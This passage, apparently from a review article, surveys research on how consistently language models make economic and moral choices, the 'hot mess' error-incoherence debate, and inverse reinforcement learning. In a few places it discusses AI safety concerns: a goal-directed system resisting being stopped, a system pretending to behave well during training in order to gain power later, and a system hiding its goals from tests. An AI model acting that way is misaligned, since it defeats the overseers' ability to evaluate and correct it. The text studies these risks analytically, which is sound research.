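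Some other differences from people made the model look less rational. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B did the opposite and gave selling prices below its buying prices. If it would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8, a dealer could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, making $2 each time. The human tendency may prevent some worthwhile trades, but nobody can exploit it this way. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may quote prices they consider fair rather than try to get the most for themselves.

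The models also almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds, an extreme form of a common human preference. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays. A larger version, Qwen3-8B, required more for longer delays, as people do, but little for short ones.

It isn't always clear whose preferences these tests measure. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it noted in its written reasoning that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30. That choice is consistent with wanting more money, but it might equally have been a guess about what the questioner expected. People in experiments also make such guesses, but they can usually spend the money they win.

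### Sensible choices based on bad estimates

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still do badly because it is wrong about the world or about itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success.

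If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that estimates its chance at 80% would therefore predict an average gain of 60 cents, but if its real chance is 50%, the average gain is zero.

Every model was overconfident, but given their own estimates, the models made roughly the decisions that expected utility theory recommends. The researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from those same decisions, which makes it easier for the theory to fit them, but the result still suggests that poor estimates caused most of the losses.

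Experience helped some models more than others. GPT-4.1 saw the results of its earlier contracts but kept accepting nearly as many, and its average profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and began to make money. It had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do, and its estimates of its chances of success fell only a little, so it seems to have mainly become more cautious. In a separate experiment on longer programming tasks, several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned were no better at predicting their success.

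People are overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which people and language models predicted how well they would do at answering trivia questions and interpreting drawings. The models' predictions were typically about as accurate as people's, or better. So overconfidence doesn't by itself justify a separate standard for machines. Developers should still try to fix it, because training a model to choose more consistently won't help much if the model misjudges its chances of success.

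The match between stated beliefs and choices may not hold in every task. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in other decision tasks and found that the answers didn't fully explain the models' choices. If a model's stated probabilities differ from whatever guides its decisions, testing either one alone would miss the mismatch.

### Ranking moral wrongs

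Consistency is fairly easy to check in choices about money, because almost everyone agrees that more is better, but moral choices provide no such guide. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could at least rank some moral wrongs consistently. They asked models which of two wrongs was worse, using short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty.

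The researchers formed all 21 possible pairs from seven kinds of wrong. They presented each pair at six levels of severity, with the two descriptions in both orders. This gave twelve sets of choices for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer before doing any reasoning.

Thirty-six of the sixty sets passed the weaker test, which required that some ranking agree with the more likely answer in every pair. The stricter test required the model to give the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A further test allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as a person's views might vary with her mood, but only thirteen sets passed.

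Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the rankings were weak or unstable. The models still did much better than chance. Only 5,040 of the 2²¹ ways to answer the 21 questions follow a ranking, so someone who tossed a coin for each pair would pass the weaker test about once in 416 attempts.

The order of the descriptions is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or how the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok 4.1 Fast once ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, then as the second least bad after the reversal. If the researchers listed the pairs in a consistent order, a model that always picked the first description could pass the test perfectly without weighing the wrongs. Its ranking would reverse when they reversed the pairs.

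Averaging each model's answers across all twelve sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then seemed to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked these two first and last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from the individual sets. A study that reported only the averages would have found stable, human-like values that the models didn't show in any single set.

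People's moral judgments also change with the order and wording of the questions, and researchers haven't settled whether people or language models are more sensitive to these changes. An earlier study that used similar statistical models found that people's moral choices were transitive. But researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, whereas they can read a language model's directly. The language models might also have done better if they had reasoned before answering, as they did in Tak and colleagues' experiments.

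### Comparing a person's score with a machine's

A fair comparison of people and models would give both the same questions, because the number of questions can affect the score. People soon get tired of answering questions about stock returns, while Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from models. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers but can't lower it, since every bet against the earlier answers is still available. A person who answers ten questions and a model that answers a thousand could therefore be equally consistent and get very different scores. Tests of purchases have the same problem, because each new budget is another chance for choices to conflict.

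A fair comparison would also have to treat memory the same way for people and models. A person who answers fourteen questions in one session can remember what she said and adjust her later answers. Models do worst when each question is asked in a separate conversation. To match that condition, researchers would have to question her on fourteen occasions, far enough apart that she forgot her earlier answers. They could instead ask the model all the questions in one conversation, where it does much better. Which comparison is more useful depends on how people will use the model. A customer who plans a whole trip in one chat mostly needs consistency within that chat, while a company that relies on thousands of separate chats needs consistency across them.

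Comparison is harder still because models can be assigned roles, and because it is unclear whether a model's many copies count as one agent. Andrews reports that telling models to answer as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced their compliance with GARP in a 2025 study by Wen. He recommends keeping the role fixed throughout a test, which prevents researchers from mistaking a difference between two roles for an inconsistency. But a company whose software plays several roles would still want to know how each one affects the software's choices.

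Some scores also depend on a model's self-reports. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined reasoning problems, economic games and psychological questionnaires, and concluded that language models were highly rational overall. One of the questionnaires measures how much people enjoy thinking. A person can answer it from experience, though perhaps inaccurately, but a model may just write what a thoughtful person would write, so its answers are much weaker evidence of rationality than its purchases or bets.

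### Giving advice and simulating people

Developers don't always want a high score. Companies and social scientists use language models to simulate people, and a simulated customer should make the mistakes that real customers make. Suppose that 30% of travellers switch from the one-stop flight to the nonstop when a website lists the bag fee separately. Software that books flights shouldn't switch at all, but a simulation of a thousand travellers should have about 300 switch. If none did, the airline would wrongly conclude that its display made no difference.

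When a model is used to simulate people, human behaviour is the standard, so GPT-3.5's near-perfect consistency would be a flaw wherever people are less consistent. The model also has to make the same errors as people, and make them as often. Tak and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-4B respond to emotions as people do. Fear generally makes people less willing to gamble. When the researchers told the model to act as if it were afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, however good the odds. When they instead altered its internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it gambled less but still responded to the payoffs, which is closer to how frightened people behave. The second method was less reliable across their other experiments.

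The same sensitivity is dangerous in a model that gives advice. If a nervous customer's tone makes the model more cautious with her money, she may get worse advice when she most needs good advice. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent but also made them respond more strongly to emotional prompts, because they could generate reasons to act on the suggested feeling.

But consistency can sometimes help a simulation. Andrews describes a 2026 study in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP. The model became much better at predicting what real consumers would buy. People are evidently consistent enough for such data to be a useful starting point, even if it misses some of their mistakes.

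### Training models on their violations

Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. Developers would generate bets or shopping problems, collect a model's answers, and penalise it for inconsistencies. For probabilities, the penalty could be the guaranteed profit from betting against the model. For purchases, it could be one minus the efficiency index, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the sandwich example. Nobody would need to label the right answers, and a second model could search for problems that the first was likely to get wrong.

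He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising a model if its answers differ. This would address the reversal over the bag fee, although a simulated customer trained this way would become less realistic.

For choices that involve both beliefs and values, Andrews recommends a third test, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain how an agent divides its money among bets. Andrews found no studies that had tried it on language models. There is some evidence that training can make models more consistent even when that isn't its purpose. In one study he cites, training models to forecast real events also made their forecasts more consistent with each other.

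Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have absurd beliefs or terrible goals. A forecaster who expects every stock to rise by 150% would incur no penalty, and neither would software that consistently booked the flights that paid it the most commission. He therefore wants developers to use the penalties alongside other kinds of training.

He also warns that the choice of axioms matters. The strictest test would penalise a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which some people consider sensible caution. GARP can penalise preferential gaps, which a developer might want. Suppose the traveller has such a gap between bundles A and B, meaning that she prefers neither and adding a sandwich or two to one of them wouldn't change that. She might then buy A on Monday and B on Tuesday without passing up anything she preferred, but her purchases would still score 0.8.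 Training on that score would push software to rank everything, including the outcomes that Thornley's shutdown proposal leaves unranked. A developer who wanted to keep those gaps could train the software on flights and sandwiches, leave shutdown out of the test problems, and then check that the gaps were still there.

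## Whether more capable agents pursue goals more coherently

People often choose inconsistently, and so do language models. If AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable, human inconsistency is a poor guide to how advanced AI will behave, and expected utility theory might eventually describe machines much better than it describes people. If they don't, people and advanced AI may be inconsistent in similar ways.

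Suppose a travel company's software books the wrong flight for one customer in fifty. It might be consistently choosing whichever flight pays the most commission, or it might be losing track of details and booking the wrong date for one customer and the wrong airport for another. Both failures harm customers, but AI safety researchers worry most about a powerful system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, because it would have a reason to keep going when people tried to stop it.

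### The expectation of convergence

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems become more rational, or more like agents, as they become more capable. Katja Grace argues that wasteful agents face pressure to become coherent, which is one reason to expect this. A second reason is that, for a complicated enough task, the simplest program that does well may be one that has a goal and works out how to reach it. Software that books flights could store a separate rule for every route, strike and storm, but a program that represents what the customer wants and plans from there might be simpler. Training that rewards good bookings could then produce a planner even if nobody intended to build one.

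If this is right, developers can't keep a system safe just by deciding not to make it an agent, since it may become one as it improves. But Krueger acknowledged the idea was not yet precise enough to accept or reject. "Capable" is hard to define without mentioning goals, and if it means "good at reaching goals", the idea is nearly true by definition. He also thought a system could be dangerous without being especially rational, if it was good enough at a few important things to outmanoeuvre people.

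### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system might be goal-directed. In the clean kind, one part of the system holds the goal, and the rest can pursue whatever goal is there. If the goal changes from reaching Cancún to reaching Lisbon, the system applies the same planning skill to the new destination. In the messy kind, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and abilities.

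Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere between coherent and messy in how they pursue goals. Somebody can hear a description of an unfamiliar task and do a decent job of it on the first try. The same person may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then reach for one without thinking. He thinks AI systems may well stay somewhat messy too, because messiness can be efficient. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail badly if she switched to cryptocurrency. The need to handle many different tasks, however, pushes towards explicit planning.

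Incoherent agents can still be dangerous, as humans show. A president who keeps breaking his diet may still be able to rig an election. So evidence that an AI system is incoherent in some respects doesn't show that it is safe.

Messiness could make it less likely, though, that a system behaves well during training only as a means of gaining power later, which is the danger that interests Carlsmith. He compares two workers on a factory farm, one who enjoys the work and one who loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. The second would probably do the job worse, because his compassion would get in the way however hard he tried. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed together like this, it may find it harder to pretend. Carlsmith also thinks that pretending may require cleaner goals than ordinary helpfulness does, since the system has to be ready to drop its good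 habits when it gets a chance to gain power.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations. One group of five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his theory.

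Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the second group generally thought an entry less coherent if the first group thought it more intelligent. AI models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence.

These ratings are opinions, and the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that people may find intelligent creatures harder to understand. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but its goals are harder for observers to identify. He also asked raters to consider several ideas together, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A traveller who loves both skiing and opera has more complicated goals than a sea anemone, but she doesn't undermine herself unless she keeps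 buying opera tickets for weeks when she is away skiing.

Even if the raters were right, a less coherent agent could be better at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses 90% of them coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with 100 units that uses 50% coherently has an effective capability of 50.

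### Errors that vary between attempts

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to look for a measure that depended less on opinion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times, compared the results with the correct ones, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Suppose the right fare is $310. One program always reports $340, while another reports $280 half the time and $340 the other half. Each has an average squared error of 900, but the first program's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers then calculated

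error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

which is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. They adapted the formula to suit each kind of task.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

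Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer-than-usual attempts at a question with shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes the variation, because a model may also write more when it can't settle on an answer.

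Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard general-knowledge questions.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias faster than variance, so a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

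They conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. They still worry about developers training AI to pursue badly chosen goals, and think that problem deserves relatively more attention.

### What a share of error leaves out

A system can improve in every respect and still get a higher error-incoherence score:

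| System | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The second system has a fifth of the first one's error, and its answers vary less from one attempt to the next. Its score is three times as high only because its bias has fallen even further than its variance. The second system is therefore better at sticking to a goal, despite its higher score.

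This is the main complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post that attacks both the paper and its publicity. Its example is a system with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of that system's error is variance, but this is no reason to think it couldn't pursue goals that people would object to. A rock, or a broken program that always gives the same answer, would be perfectly coherent by this measure. The post also complains that the paper emphasises the cases where error-incoherence rose with size, when it stayed the same or fell in most experiments. It points out that the small networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

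Hägele and colleagues chose a relative measure because bias and variance both fall as models improve. The absolute amounts therefore mostly show that better models make fewer errors, whereas the share shows what kind of errors remain. This is useful to know, since different errors need different remedies. For example, averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but leaves bias alone, which is roughly what the researchers found with o4-mini. Averaging six answers would cut the second system's total error from 0.08 to 0.03, but the first system's only from 0.40 to about 0.32. (This works for estimating a fare. It is not much help to a customer whose software has already booked six flights.)

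In a reply to the post, written on their behalf, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for safety. They said they had studied only whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, not how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one long attempt fit together. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

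Even with a better name, the measure would be fairly weak evidence about a model's goals, though it is good evidence about how predictable the model's errors are. One commenter argued that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, so varied failures are some evidence that a system has no such goal. This is reasonable, but there are plenty of exceptions. If five airlines pay the same commission, software whose only goal is commission might book a different one on each attempt, and much of its error would count as variance. Software that always misses the bag fee would have a consistent bias without any goal of overcharging people. Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. And a system that hid its goals during testing would show only its ordinary mistakes.

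### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a trend in *Utility Engineering* that looks much more like convergence. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs, presenting the options in both orders.

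Larger models had more consistent preferences. The researchers picked sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices would form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. A single utility function, with some random noise, also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

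The trend extended to gambles. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible outcomes. The researchers inferred the utility of gambles from each model's choices and found that the two values were closer in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

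Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models were more decisive, and treat this as a sign of completeness. But they told the models to answer only "A" or "B", so the test couldn't reveal preferential gaps.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) both supports and complicates these results. It repeated the method with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and government policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The paper's main claim, though, is that a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not try harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

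Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when the options get slightly better or worse. A traveller who prefers a $310 flight to the train, for example, should also prefer the same flight at $290. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, made seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as the less attractive ones.

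When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But they passed only 59.5% of the comparisons with other outcomes, on average. Size didn't reliably help, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family show:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
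| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their test counts one small dip across the seven versions as a failure, even though a steadily rising curve usually fitted the choices well. But a model that ignored the improvements completely would pass, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little on average from one version to the next, got the highest score. The study is good evidence that Mazeika and colleagues' test misses some inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that the models have no stable preferences.

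Other researchers question whether a single utility function is the right description. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied the numbers that models give when asked questions such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They found large inconsistencies in six models that no single utility function could reproduce. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, which a model might get wrong even if its own were consistent, but flight software has to make the same kind of judgment.

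Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Its choices overall could then be inconsistent, just as a board's votes can be circular even when each member is consistent. If a model instead has one ranking and some random noise, and it picks a nonstop flight over a one-stop 70% of the time and the one-stop over an overnight flight 80% of the time, it should pick the nonstop over the overnight flight at least 80% of the time. Seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, in nearly every combination of model and task. A mixture of rankings often predicted their choices better than a single ranking with noise.

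The number of rankings needed to describe a model's answers varied. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers to moral dilemmas, but its preferences among jokes took about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which isotopes last longest took the equivalent of about four. There is only one correct order for isotopes, so at least some of these rankings must reflect confusion rather than competing values.

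Majority choices can hide this variation, as averages did in Wasson and colleagues' study of moral wrongs. If a model uses one ranking 70% of the time and another 30%, its majority choices will follow the first ranking perfectly, but three customers in ten will get advice based on the second.

### How reasoning can have both effects

Mazeika and colleagues' results conflict with Hägele and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's choices between different outcomes were consistent with each other, while Hägele and colleagues checked whether repeated attempts at one task went wrong in the same way. A model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently and still make a different mistake each time it tried to repair the same piece of software.

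The findings on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Tak and colleagues found that models followed the axioms of expected utility more closely when they reasoned before answering, and reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent. But Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance.

Both can be true of the same model. Suppose that, without reasoning, flight software is usually misled by the split bag fee and also makes a few random slips. Its bias² is 0.30 and its variance 0.10, like the first system in the table of errors. With reasoning, it adds up the prices and is almost never misled by the display, so its bias² falls to 0.02. The extra steps give it more chances to misread a number, but it also catches many of its old slips, so its variance falls to 0.06. Its choices are now much more consistent, and its total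 error is four-fifths lower. Its error-incoherence still rises from 0.25 to 0.75, because reasoning reduced bias² by a larger proportion than variance.

It also matters why the reasoning is long. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The sharp rise in error-incoherence came from attempts that ran longer than usual without a larger budget. So extra time can help a model even if it tends to reason longest when it is struggling. A traveller may choose better after comparing fares for ten minutes than for one, but if she usually takes ten minutes and today takes forty, she is probably confused.

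More capable systems also get longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues note that variation builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose software has a 1% chance of a random slip at each step and never notices its slips. It will slip at least once in about 63% of 100-step tasks. A version with half the chance of a slip at each step would do so in only about 39% of those tasks, but in about 87% of 400-step tasks. Real systems catch some of their own mistakes, so the true figures should be lower. Similarly, an experienced travel agent may make more mistakes than a trainee because she gets the round-the-world trips. To find out which of them is more reliable, their employer would have to give them both the same trips to book.

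## How rational a machine should assume people are when it infers what they want

Software that works for a traveller often has to infer what she wants from her past bookings, some of which were probably mistakes. Suppose she paid $340 for a nonstop flight when the website listed the one-stop as $270 plus $40 for the bag. She may have misjudged the one-stop's total of $310. If the software assumes that she always chooses perfectly, it will conclude that a nonstop flight is worth at least $30 more to her, and will pay the extra even on websites where she would have seen the total and taken the one-stop.

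Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function, which scores outcomes. In the inverse problem, a program estimates the reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently developed very similar methods.

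Copying what people do gives a program little guidance in new situations. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so past behaviour couldn't show directly what would happen if the government cut them. Economists inferred what Danish car owners want and used the result to predict the effects of a cut. The largest published application of this kind of inference that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which inferred drivers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips. They report that this improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%.

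### The rationality parameter

Both fields usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard model, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(b))

Here U(a) is the utility of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β is the rationality parameter from MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. The higher it is, the more reliably someone picks the best option. For a choice between two fares, the formula becomes

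P(cheaper fare) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the utility of the cheaper fare minus that of the other. Suppose the traveller takes the cheaper fare 73% of the time. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits this exactly, since 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 10 with β = 0.1 fits just as well, because only the product of the two numbers matters. She may care a little about the price and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly.

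If β were the same for all her choices, this wouldn't matter, because utility scales are arbitrary. But suppose she also picks the quieter of two hotels 73% of the time. If she is equally careful with flights and hotels, she cares as much about the quieter hotel as about the cheaper fare. If she books hotels late at night, when her β is 0.1 instead of 1, she cares ten times as much about the quieter hotel. Software that plans her whole trip on a fixed budget has to distinguish these cases to weigh a cheaper fare against a quieter hotel.

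The formula also doesn't show whether the other 27% of her flight choices were mistakes. Economists usually assume they weren't. In their version of the model, as Rawat and Rust explain, people choose the best option given everything they know, and their choices look random only because researchers can't see all of it. The traveller may have paid more on some days because her sister was on the flight. If so, the software should pay more when her sister flies again, but if she was just tired, it should book the cheaper fare.

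Her beliefs matter too. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which infers language models' preferences from their decisions about medical diagnoses, points out that one choice can fit different preferences if the beliefs behind it differ. Suppose the traveller pays $50 for the right to cancel a $310 ticket for a full refund. If she cares only about the average cost, paying makes sense when she thinks her chance of cancelling is above 50 ÷ 310, or about 16%. If she pays even though she thinks the chance is 5%, she must dislike the risk of losing the $310.

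### Why behaviour can't settle the question

More data will not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

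p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that a machine already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't teach it anything. It still can't work out R, because any reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. These four explanations all predict the same bookings:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the software should book for her |
|---|---|---|
| Good flights at a low total price | Fairly well, but split fees mislead her | The best-value flight, however the website displays it |
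| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Whatever she would have booked, reversals included |
| Nothing | By habits that would be the same whatever she wanted | Anything |
| Bad flights at a high total price | As if she wanted the opposite | The worst-value flight |

In the second explanation, she gets a reward for whatever she does, as with the utility function of Rohin Shah's twitching robot. A planner that always picks the action with the lowest score would explain her behavior equally well if everything she does scores −1 and everything else scores 0.

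Scientists often handle this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states an explanation. Every explanation that fits must reproduce her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The second and third explanations need only a few more lines than that, so they are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be. The fourth is almost exactly as simple as the first, since a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of the goal and having the planner reverse it back.

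The first explanation, which nearly everyone would accept, is probably more complicated than the second and third because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim by pointing to how intricate human biases are, not by proving it. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for various goods, and seemed to affect chocolate more than wine. They also admit that an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

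This ambiguity matters because software that helps the traveller has to do more than predict her choices, and the first and fourth explanations would lead it to book opposite flights. In most sciences, such ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, people can use either one.

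Looking inside a person might help a machine infer what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, a reader might be able to tell from her code whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to be sure what each variable stood for, and the brain has no labelled variables.

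### Modelling particular mistakes

Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if people don't choose the way a model assumes, the model will still produce a definite reward function, but that function may not be theirs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model that allows only for random errors would infer that she wants to smoke, because random errors wouldn't lead her to smoke every day.

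Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for false beliefs and a bias called hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, people value a reward that is d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its full value. They would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But they would choose $110 in 31 days (which feels like $3.44) over $100 in 30 days ($3.23), then change their minds on day 30.

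In one of their examples, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another woman with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs, biases and random error, and calculates how probable each one is given the route. After three trips, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café, it calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café.

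This shows that a program doesn't have to assume people most want what they most often choose, but it is weak evidence that the program infers their preferences correctly. The 54% figure had a margin of error of seven points, so people in general may be evenly split. The walker was also imaginary, so the researchers could check the program only against human judgment, and they hoped later work would find a better standard. The program also treats the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias, which is disputed. Someone who thinks the smell of doughnuts really changes people's tastes could accept the same predictions and conclude that the walker got what she wanted.

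People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. Suppose a machine knows only that her choices improve over time, with her average loss from poor ones shrinking towards zero. It can do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite, but it cannot reliably work out how much she likes each option, whatever method it uses. Flight software in this position could learn which airline a traveller prefers, but not whether she would pay $50 more to fly with it. The researchers get stronger results by assuming that she follows the exponential formula and that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, but the machine then needs to know β.

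The same difficulty arises when people try to infer what language models want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the priorities assigned to models through personas with those implied by the models' choices. Estimating the models' preferences and their imperfections in decision-making together predicted new choices better than assuming the models pursued their assigned priorities, even when that assumption allowed for errors.

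### What language models assume about people

Language models have learned a lot about people from text, so they can guess what someone wants without an explicit formula. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on predicting people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

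When the models reasoned step by step, they tended to predict that people would take whichever option paid more on average. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with this rule at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely, but their predictions also correlated less with people's choices.

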